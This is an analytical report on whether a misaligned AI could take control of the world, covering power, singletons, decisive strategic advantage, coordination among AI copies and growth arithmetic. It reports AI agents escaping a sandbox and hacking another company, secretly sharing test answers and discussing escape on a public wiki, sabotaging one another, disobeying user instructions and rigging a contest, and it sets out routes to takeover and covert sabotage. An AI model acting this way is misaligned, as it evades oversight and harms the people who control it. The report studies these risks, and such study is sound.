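# Could a single AI system gain control over a world of many independent powers, and would it need a body to do so?

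## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize enough power that people no longer decide how civilisation goes. In the most extreme version, a single AI system controls the whole world. Many people find this hard to believe because the AI is software with no body, running on chips in data centres that people own, guard, cool and supply with electricity. It would also face about 200 states with their armies and police, the firms that make and move almost everything, and a public of some eight billion people. A power holder is any state, army, firm or movement that can act on its own and refuse orders from the rest. To control the world, the AI would have to get all the power holders, or at least all the ones that matter, to do what it wants and keep doing it.

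The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than any person at all such tasks could therefore design a still better machine, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out three courses this could take. If each gain in intelligence makes the next much harder to get, the process dies out. If each gain enables roughly one more of the same size, AI speeds up the economy, but no single AI has much influence beside seven billion people who are also inventing things. If each gain enables far more than that, the first AI to reach that point improves its own software, buys or steals more hardware, and soon holds technology that nobody else has. Yudkowsky defends this last course, called a "hard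 takeoff", and it is the one in which a single ruler is easiest to imagine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had meanwhile named a world with one ruler a "singleton". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* connected the two ideas by arguing that the first superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, might get far enough ahead to form a singleton.

No superintelligence exists in December 2026, but AI agents do. These are programs that take a goal and work towards it through many steps on a computer, writing and running code as they go. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that these agents now play a crucial part in building new AI, which they think is arguably an early stage of Good's loop. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes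 change their behaviour in response. Rendall and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts. In summer 2026, during a test at the AI company OpenAI, agents found a way to communicate that nobody had planned, reached the internet and hacked into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, for days. Hacking a company is far less than governing a country, but the question of what such software could do against resistance no longer belongs only to fiction.

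### Two kinds of power and three ways of losing it

"Power" can mean at least two things, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes them in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power-to is the capacity to bring things about in the world, and it can come from money, factories, computers or knowledge. Power-over is the capacity to make others do what they would not otherwise do. A hermit with a good axe has some power-to but no power-over, while a blackmailer may have the reverse.

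Power over people does not always wrong or weaken them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for the sake of their careers and wellbeing. It would be odd to call the players disempowered. Bales therefore reserves the word domination for illegitimate power-over. Bales mostly leaves open what makes it illegitimate, though it plausibly matters a lot whether the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it, or without having to take those interests into account. On one well-known view, domination does not require any use of the power, so a master who never gives an order still dominates the slave.

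People could lose power in two further ways. Incapacitation, in Bales's vocabulary, is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming ties with others and doing something worthwhile. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The term applies to the species as a whole, so humanity under a human dictator is not disenfranchised in this sense, because a human still decides. Either loss can happen without the other. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Those people are not incapacitated, but humanity is disenfranchised because it has no say in nearly everything that happens. Disenfranchisement matters most for a takeover, because a takeover is defined by who makes the decisions.

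### Why an AI's gain need not be a human loss

The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed for artificial agents in general. It holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system that only wants to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, locate the danger in indifference rather than hatred, because an AI may have other uses for the energy and materials people need to live. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the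 thesis using decision theory and found support for some of the supposed common aims but not others. Bales and colleagues add that the thesis must apply to the goals future systems will actually have, which may be untypical of goals in general. These doubts deserve an answer, but they concern whether an AI would seek power. From here on, this report assumes that one does, and that its goals are misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what its developers or users intend. The open question is whether it could succeed.

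Granting that much does not yet put people under anyone's thumb. It is tempting to argue that the AI gains power, that one side's gain in power is the other side's loss, and that people therefore lose it. Bales lays the argument out in full:

- Whenever one party gains power-over, another party loses power.
- AI systems will gain power-to.
- Therefore people will lose power.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises are about different kinds of power. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, and one agent can gain power-to without others losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to, at least through the money it brings, and the patients gain it too. An AI that invented better mining methods or cheaper medicines could make everyone more capable.

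So the believer needs a further argument, and Bales offers two. An AI might want power over people as a means to its other ends, because people can do useful work for it and because people left alone might switch it off or build a competitor. Or it might harm people without giving them orders, by taking scarce resources and leaving others without. Even if it takes nothing from anyone, it may change the surroundings people depend on, as someone who cuts down a forest also changes the neighbours' surroundings without their having a say.

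How bad either of these gets depends on what Bales calls the scope of the goal. A trading system that has to advise on one purchase within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one that aims to make money without limit, by any means and forever, has a use for all of them and might treat even slight human interference as something to suppress. Whether training will produce such unlimited goals is an unsettled empirical question. Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the strong assumptions of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. That seems right, so anyone who claims that an AI could rule the world has to show how power-to would turn into power-over, on a scale no human conqueror has managed.

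### What it would mean to control the world

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) offers a good definition of rule on that scale. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The definition is deliberately broad, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

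Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states to international bodies. A world republic would also be a singleton, so this trend is weak evidence for AI rule in particular. Scholars of international relations call the present order anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive lead in AI could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy, and that the AI itself might end up at the top if it escaped its makers' control.

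An AI controls the world when it can get every power holder to act, or refrain from acting, as it wishes on any major matter, and no power holder, alone or in alliance, can take that ability away. The first condition is power-over with the widest possible reach, and the second makes that power last. An AI can have this control without using it, and without winning every small dispute, just as a government can control a country without stopping every theft.

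An AI would need some advantage to gain control. Bostrom's 2014 book calls a sufficient one a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". The definition specifies the result but not what would produce it, so judging whether an AI has such an advantage requires knowing the powers it faces as well as its own abilities. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not do so today. For the same reason, assuming only that the AI is superintelligent does not help much. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable,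 as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer, but it does not estimate how large a lead would be enough.

Much smaller advantages could still be terrible. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, which Sotala defines as serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that wiped out most of humanity and itself in the same attack would have had this kind of advantage but would not have gained control of the world. Sotala also explains why an AI might strike before it could win outright. If several AI systems are each preparing a bid for dominance, one might act on a slim chance of success because it expects that chance to shrink as the others get time to move first. Evidence that AI could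 cause a disaster is therefore not evidence that it could govern, though people on both sides of the debate sometimes treat it as if it were.

Three imaginary cases help to test these definitions.

Suppose an AI could destroy every state on Earth but could not get any of them to do anything. It would have far more than a major strategic advantage, but it would not control the world. Destruction does not take unusual intelligence, since, as Sotala remarks, whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. The closest thing to a real test of whether destructive power brings control came in the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Pimpale recalls in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several American hawks, some of them senior officers, wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it caught up. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence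 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought that such an attack could have won America the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and guessed that losing a few cities would only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe.

Nobody ran that experiment, but the reply identifies the gap. A ruler needs people who carry out orders, and bombing cities does not provide them. A threat of destruction can produce obedience if the other side believes it and the threatener could withstand the consequences of carrying it out. An AI would struggle to withstand them if its power stations and repair crews belonged to the states it threatened. If it attacked anyway and left no survivors, humanity would be disenfranchised because no one would be left to decide anything, but the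 AI would have only what it could run by itself.

Now take an AI that leaves governments to tax, legislate and quarrel as they please, and reliably stops anyone from building a rival to it. By Pimpale's standard this is a decisive advantage. Pimpale counts an actor as having one if it is both able and plausibly willing to keep everyone else from developing stronger technology while it carries on developing its own, on the reasoning that such an actor will come to dominate in the end. (Willingness matters for democracies, which might never use a weapon that a terrorist group would. In the case of an AI that seeks power, it is already part of the assumption.)

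Whether this AI meets Bostrom's definition is less certain, because it protects its supremacy but leaves taxes and borders alone. The 2014 reading group had a similar difficulty. One member wanted to call an agency a singleton even if all it could do was hold back the pressures of evolutionary competition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that such a limited agency would matter much, or even that the idea had a clear meaning.

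Whether the AI has control in this case depends on why it can block its rivals. If it is stronger than everyone else in every area, it could redraw the borders tomorrow, so it has control that it chooses not to use. Bostrom allows for such a ruler, a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions and is almost undetectable in daily life. If the AI relies on one trick, such as hidden access to other developers' computers, it has a veto over one technology for as long as the trick works. Pimpale's inference from blocking to dominating holds only if the block is permanent.

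The hardest of the three cases is an AI that every government obeys by choice. It may resemble Allen's coach, and whether it dominates anyone then depends on one's theory of legitimacy. Allen discusses a strict view, on which power-over avoids being domination only if its holder uses it for the benefit of the people under it, and a looser one, which requires only that those people benefit. Control is a separate matter, and it depends on whether the governments could stop obeying. While they can dismiss the AI and run their countries without it the next day, they are the highest decision-makers and the AI is a trusted adviser. Once they can no longer do without it, or none of them dares to be the first to try, the AI is in control, even if its orders are still called recommendations. This change could be so gradual that no one could say when it happened.

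### The argument in five steps

Given these definitions, the claim that a misaligned AI could take control of the world by its own efforts depends on five premises.

1. Many copies of the AI can act as one agent.
2. That agent can gain a lead that others cannot match.
3. The others fail to unite against it in time.
4. It can apply force or pressure without a body of its own.
5. It can survive without the consent of those it rules.

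A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and thousands can run at the same time. Without premise 1, they would be a crowd of similar programs with no common policy, so there would be no single ruler. Premise 2 can hold even if people remain better at some things. Sotala points out that an AI would have to surpass people only at whatever abilities turn out to be crucial for taking over, and suggests social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates for doing major damage. But brilliance alone would not satisfy the premise, because the AI must have a lead over a whole world of rivals, many of which will have AI of their own.

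Premise 3 is that balancing will not work. Balancing is when weaker powers join forces or arm themselves to stop the strongest from dominating. The large number of power holders, which makes the claim look absurd at first, protects against domination only if they balance. The body objection, that an AI cannot dominate people because it has no physical presence, is a denial of premise 4. Given the first imaginary case, premise 4 has to refer to pressure that gets people to do things, since the ability to hurt them is not enough.

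Popular accounts discuss premise 5 the least. Its most demanding form is self-sufficiency, the ability of an AI to keep its hardware, power and supply chains going without human labour. An AI without this ability might still keep control if it could make people do the upkeep, but it would then depend on them. Bales notes that such an AI may find trade an easier and safer way than force to get what it needs.

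The premises depend on one another. With a large enough lead, an AI could beat even a united world, so premise 3 would hardly matter, but with a modest lead the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the others hesitate. Premises 4 and 5 would both be more likely to hold if the AI could build and command its own machines. A sceptic needs to refute only one premise, but must do so for every size of lead that the AI might plausibly reach.

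An AI could also bypass most of the chain, because people might give it control, or enough control that it can take the rest. Bales and colleagues mention armies that hand their drones over to AI because it flies them well. Sotala lists several motives for setting an AI free, from competition between firms to sincere confidence that it is safe. Sotala also describes an AI that never gets free and officially only advises a company, but in effect runs it, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. On this route, the AI doesn't need to defeat anyone in a war or build up a secret lead. It also doesn't need a body, because the people who carry out its advice already have bodies, offices and budgets. However, the arrangement must become one that people cannot undo.

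If people willingly give an AI power, that does not count as a takeover under the definition, because the AI seizes nothing, though humanity may end up just as disenfranchised. An AI could also be given some of its power and seize the rest. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a large technology company lets an AI guide its strategy and grows too powerful for society to stop. Meanwhile, code that the AI wrote, which the company's employees find hard to understand, secretly sabotages everyone else's AI projects.

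## Whether many copies of an AI can act as one ruler

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone. A dictator needs other people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and guard the palace, and any of them might refuse. An AI running as thousands of copies might not need these people, but only if the copies can do these jobs and follow a common plan. If the copies disagree, or if outsiders can bribe or trick them one at a time, the AI has much the same problem as the dictator.

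### Why human rulers need backers

Selectorate theory is a simple model of this dependence. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the winning coalition is a large share of the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few generals, security chiefs and rich businesspeople. A leader can buy the support of a small coalition with private gifts, but gifts to a large one would cost too much, so its leader has to provide policies that work for everyone.

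What a leader has to pay backers depends on the number of people in the selectorate (S), the number in the winning coalition (W), and the revenue the leader can hand out (R). A backer who deserts to a challenger has a W/S chance of joining the new coalition, where an equal share of the revenue is worth R/W. Deserting is therefore worth R/S on average, and the leader has to pay each backer slightly more than that. The whole coalition costs about R × W/S, and the leader keeps the rest. With a selectorate of 10,000, a coalition of 100 and revenue of $1 billion, each backer costs about $100,000 and the leader keeps about $990 million.

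Backers in this example settle for small rewards because the leader could easily replace them. The tsars drew their senior officials from the aristocracy, whereas Stalin could promote almost anyone, and his subordinates knew it. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a ruling elite often have power of their own, which they would keep if the leader fell, so they may demand larger rewards than the model predicts. Either way, a human ruler always needs some backers, so W never reaches zero. Backers can bring a leader down without rebelling, by staying at home when a crowd attacks the palace.

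### Replacing the people who can refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let one person stage a coup without human supporters. Soldiers, civil servants and workers have some power today because the state needs their labour. If AI systems and robots could do that labour and obeyed only one person, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order, and strikes would fail. The ruler could later replace even any allies who had helped with the coup.

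The plotter would not need to automate a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene. AI workers would also be plentiful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, if AI by then does as much with a given amount of computation as the human brain does. They say all this would require AI far beyond that of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers.

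The plotters in this argument are mostly people, such as heads of state, generals and AI company executives, so it is unclear how much of it applies to an AI that acts for itself.

An AI whose copies already share its goals would not need to make them loyal, as a human plotter would. The human would also have to hide the machines' loyalty from inspectors, and a mistake could leave the plotter with an army that follows the law. Forethought mentions a related danger, that a plotter might unknowingly use misaligned AI systems, win the coup, and then lose power to them.

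An AI lacks the starting position of a human plotter such as a president, who is already commander-in-chief and can press for military robots that put presidential orders first. An AI holds no office, so people would have to place its copies in armies and ministries, or the AI would have to get them in by deception. If governments bought military AI from several developers, as Forethought recommends, copies of one model would control only some of the machines.

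W would also stay above zero for an AI that had robot soldiers but still needed people to run its power stations and replace its chips. Those people would belong to the winning coalition, which includes everyone whose refusal would bring the ruler down. Copies of the AI could replace a ruler's clerks and informers long before machines could replace these workers.

### When copies are one agent

Copies of a model start out with the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. This makes them similar, but identical twins are also similar and are still two people. To count as one agent in the sense premise 1 requires, copies should come from the same trained model, have the same goals, share enough information to follow a common plan, and have no reason to compete with one another.

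The condition about goals is the least obvious, because copies with identical weights can still have conflicting goals. If training gives a model the goal that as many theorems as possible exist, every copy shares that goal and will give up its computers to another copy that can use them better. If the goal is instead to prove more theorems than anyone else, each copy aims to outdo the others, so their goals conflict. A good test of whether copies share a goal is whether each would let the others switch it off when that helped achieve the goal.

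The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* names three things that can go wrong among AI agents. Agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents with the same goals may still fail to cooperate, which is called miscoordination. Agents may also collude, which means cooperating in ways the rest of society does not want, and a takeover by copies would be an extreme case of this. Copies could sometimes miscoordinate and still act as one ruler, just as armies lose messages and still win wars. Conflict is more serious because it gives outsiders a chance to turn some copies against the rest.

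The AI company Anthropic quite easily produced conflict between copies of the same model. In its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started three copies of a Claude model, which did not know at first that the others existed, and told each to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. Over four hours, copies of every model in the study came to believe that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept stopping the others' work, and disguised harmful code as a rival's.

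The researchers ran 120 such episodes per model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had locked the others out. In several Mythos 5 episodes the copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their users' instructions and accepted the result. (The copy that was working in the language Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.)

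So identical weights do not guarantee that copies will act together. But the conflict came from the instructions, and a misaligned AI with its own goals might only pretend to follow its instructions. Its copies would then have less to fight about. If anything, the truces in which copies dropped their orders slightly support the view that many copies could act as one ruler, because the copies settled a dispute among themselves by disobeying people.

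Another result from the same research is harder to reconcile with the idea that copies would act as one. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. Although the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. Copies might be expected to cooperate, since each can predict that the others will choose as it does, but these agents wanted different things even though they thought alike.

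Copies that spend months in different places, such as a bank and an army, would come to know and believe different things. It is less clear whether their goals would change as well. If they did, the AI could shut down the copy that had drifted and start a fresh one from the original, a remedy that human organisations lack. This works only if the other copies can see the drift and the drifting copy does not resist. Replacement should be routine for copies that pass the test of letting the others switch them off.

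### What large teams of agents can already do

Agent teams grew quickly in 2026. In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. By November, Anthropic had run a team of 1,000 agents.

The best descriptions of how such teams work come from mathematics. In 11 days, dozens of Anthropic's agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. A platform that recorded which statements still needed proof solved this problem. People mostly just offered encouragement and occasional comments on priorities.

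*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a repeat with 1,000 agents, without the special platform or a researcher directing the work. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database, and each had its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with no internet access. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the original. The team had help, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier run.

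This is good evidence that a thousand copies can pursue one aim under one leader, but weaker evidence that they could govern. A proof divides into pieces, and Lean rejects any piece that is wrong, so one careless agent can't do much damage. In government, the pieces depend on one another and nothing checks them automatically.

Anthropic tested how well agents work together by asking teams of 10 to 80 of them to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were bad, with baffling interfaces. As the teams grew, a smaller share of proposed changes made it into the game, and the drop was steep for older models. Eighty copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, few of which were adopted. Newer models such as Opus 4.8 avoided clashes mainly by rarely editing each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 both shared its work and got most of it accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made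 little difference.

Teamwork also did not always make the agents more efficient. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. But the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and there the two methods found about as many flaws for the same effort. The team's advantage was that its members could choose where to look, and they began to specialise without anyone assigning them roles.

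All these teams cooperated because someone had asked them to, but in spring 2026, agents from OpenAI cooperated without permission. They turned an old German wiki for programmers into a message board, where they exchanged test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. The agents posted 18,000 messages in six weeks, using 3,700 names they had chosen for themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* reports that the activity began in May and that outside researchers found it only in late August, when OpenAI had already known about it for some weeks. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more such sites.

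OpenAI called the episode misalignment. Fortune (2026) compares it with the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents had used one of OpenAI's file-sharing services in much the same way. Such sharing can make agents more dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws on figures OpenAI presented at a security conference, and finds that agents used methods others had posted to carry out an attack they might have failed at alone.

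For premise 1, the wiki shows that agents can find a way to share information when their developers have not provided one. It shows little about their loyalty to one another, because no agent had to give up anything, including its own chance of success, to help the others by posting a test answer. The agents also wrote on a public page, where anyone could easily discover plans for a revolt.

### Could an AI trust the agents it delegates to?

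The economist Joshua Gans doubts that an AI could safely create the helpers it would need. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models a world where stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones, and where one AI's only goal is to make paperclips.

1. The AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. To gain power, it therefore has to switch on a specialist in gaining power.
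3. The specialist would become stronger than the AI that made it, and would want all resources for its own goal.
4. It would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's.
5. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off, because a few paperclips are better than none.

The paperclip AI thus has the same problem with its specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. It can safely switch on AIs that do research, since in the model these have no power to take anything, but it has to get its materials by trade. Gans argues that giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized would not solve the problem, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished. It would keep gathering power in case it needed more, and would use up resources that could have become paperclips.

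The argument holds given its assumptions, but the assumption in step 1 does not fit copies well. Gans accepts that the conclusion would not apply to an "integrated" AI, which can learn new things while holding itself to its original goals. An AI that runs many copies of itself is not quite integrated in this sense, but it does not need a specialist with a separate goal either. In the Fermat run, the leader and the helpers were the same model in different roles, and no helper was more capable than the leader.

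Gans's argument is much stronger against an AI that wants to build a better model than itself. Retraining might change the goals, and an AI that cannot check its successor's goals faces the same problem its own developers did. A cautious AI might therefore only copy itself and forgo the rapid self-improvement that a large lead could require. To gain a runaway lead and stay unified, it would have to solve the alignment problem first. It might also take the risk of building a successor without solving that problem, if it expected its developers to replace it anyway. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoids the question by assuming an AI strong enough to control its sub-agents, which is the harder case for people.

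### How much a ruler has to know

To rule, even a perfectly united group of copies would have to know what was going on. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy runs on. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and it is scattered among millions of people. Prices allow people to act on it without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

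An AI could put copies of itself in every port and warehouse, where the local knowledge is. Factory managers in planned economies often lied to the centre, but copies that shared the AI's goals would have no motive to do so. They would also have to recognise which facts matter to the other copies. In one of the Anthropic experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among them. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

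Judging by that last figure, an AI should pool its facts in one copy instead of having its copies discuss them. This would work for a hiring decision but hardly for a world economy, where nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. Hayek's argument therefore still applies to an AI that tries to plan everything.

A ruler doesn't have to plan the economy. Emperors taxed provinces whose farming they knew little about. Thompson applies an idea of the economist Mancur Olson to an AI with no rivals and a population that cannot flee. Such an AI has what Olson called an encompassing interest in what people produce, because it can take more when they produce more. If it is patient, it takes a share and leaves them enough to keep working, even if its only goal is to make paperclips. It can leave the planning to markets and adjust its share by trial and error.

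The AI must itself find out who is building a rival AI or planning to cut its power supply, and the people who know will try to hide it. So its copies' ability to detect lies matters more here than their ability to run a factory. Anthropic tested this ability by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar, but nobody had warned it that there might be one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

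Human officials also fall for lies, but they tend to fall for different ones, while copies make the same mistakes. When 30 agents started on an early version of the fantasy game together, 18 of them independently gave their part of the project the same name. A lie that works on one copy will probably work on many, and people who discovered it could use it against the whole government at once.

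## How large a lead over everyone else it would need

Even a perfectly united AI would have rivals, and premise 2 holds that it could get so far ahead that they could not match it. Its lead could be in time, measured by how long the next-best actor would need to get to where the leader is now. It could also be in ability, meaning how much better the leader performs today, or in resources, meaning how much more it has in computers, money, factories or weapons. An AI could be a year ahead of every other AI and own nothing, so believers in premise 2 have to explain how one kind of lead would produce the others.

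### How a head start turns into ability and resources

The faster ability grows, the larger the advantage a given lead in time provides. If ability doubles every d months, a leader that is t months ahead is 2^(t/d) times as able as its rival. With a three-month lead, the leader is 1.19 times as able if ability doubles yearly, and 8 times as able if it doubles monthly.

Current AI falls between these two cases. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, an AI three months ahead can complete tasks 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as its rival can.

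The formula assumes that the rival follows the same path at the same speed and never copies the leader. It also doesn't show how much power the ratio gives the leader. Nobody knows whether an AI that can complete tasks 1.7 times as long would win a conflict slightly more often or nearly always.

Resources can grow in the same way. Suppose an actor starts with 1% of world output and increases its output tenfold each year, while everyone else's grows 5% a year. The actor has nearly half of world output after two years and about 90% after three. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the actor's output only doubles each year, it has 3.5% of the total after two years and needs more than seven years to reach half.

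Growing tenfold in a year means doubling about every three and a half months, which no economy has ever done. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think such growth might become possible once robots can do almost all skilled manual work. They imagine a $100,000 robot that works about five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year, and so pays for itself in under six months. They expect that industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months. As evidence that even faster growth is physically possible, they cite fruit flies, which can double their biomass in less than a week, though planning rules can slow industrial growth in a way that they don't slow flies.

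The rest of the world would probably grow faster than the 5% assumed in the 1% calculation, because the actor would have to buy land, ore and machines from others, and those sales would make them richer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and equipment, and nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of such capital, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought first thought this unlikely, estimating that capital would take about a year to double once AI can do all human work, but later added that faster growth had come to seem more plausible.

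### Why a short lead might be enough

A hard takeoff, in Yudkowsky's sense, is the easiest way for a short lead to become decisive. Suppose an AI takes twelve months to double its ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same course three months behind. After eighteen months, the leader is only about 1.4 times as able as the rival. But it finishes its tenth doubling, at about 1,000 times its original ability, before the rival finishes its third.

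No real system could keep this up for long, because experiments take time, chips run out, and researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. But the leader would not need to if it could use those few months to stop the rival.

In the discussion under Katja Grace's post, Christiano agreed that very fast change would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but doubted that such a jump was likely. Without such a jump, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. By one estimate, a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and Christiano noted that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant replied that a team doesn't need half the economy if it can steal, or if it can gain control of a crucial part such as the armies. Grace argued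 that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, its improvements come mainly from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

A decisive lead might not require a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumes that AI will bring about something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. Kokotajlo still sees at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would be able to take over the world.

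Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910 on a scale like chess ratings, where a player with that lead wins about 90% of the time. On this view, several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the same advantage would take a lead of only about four months to three years.

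A project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and its closest rival makes 10, and both keep theirs secret while the others together publish 100. After a year the leader can use 112 discoveries and the rival 110, and the gap grows by two every year. If discoveries also help to make further discoveries, the gap grows faster.

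Kokotajlo's comparison has two weaknesses. Germany in 1939 was a whole country, with millions of soldiers and the factories to arm them, while an AI project that is "thirty years ahead" is ahead only in AI, and its factories are no better than anyone else's. The arithmetic also overstates the lead. In Kokotajlo's own sketch of a gradual takeoff, leaks and spying cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would be worth thirty years only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast.

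### How rivals could keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) might not give a decisive advantage if the runner-up arrived soon afterwards. AGI is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Level 30 might easily defeat level 15, but no level need give a decisive advantage over the one just below it. They add that military strength may depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better software does not produce overnight.

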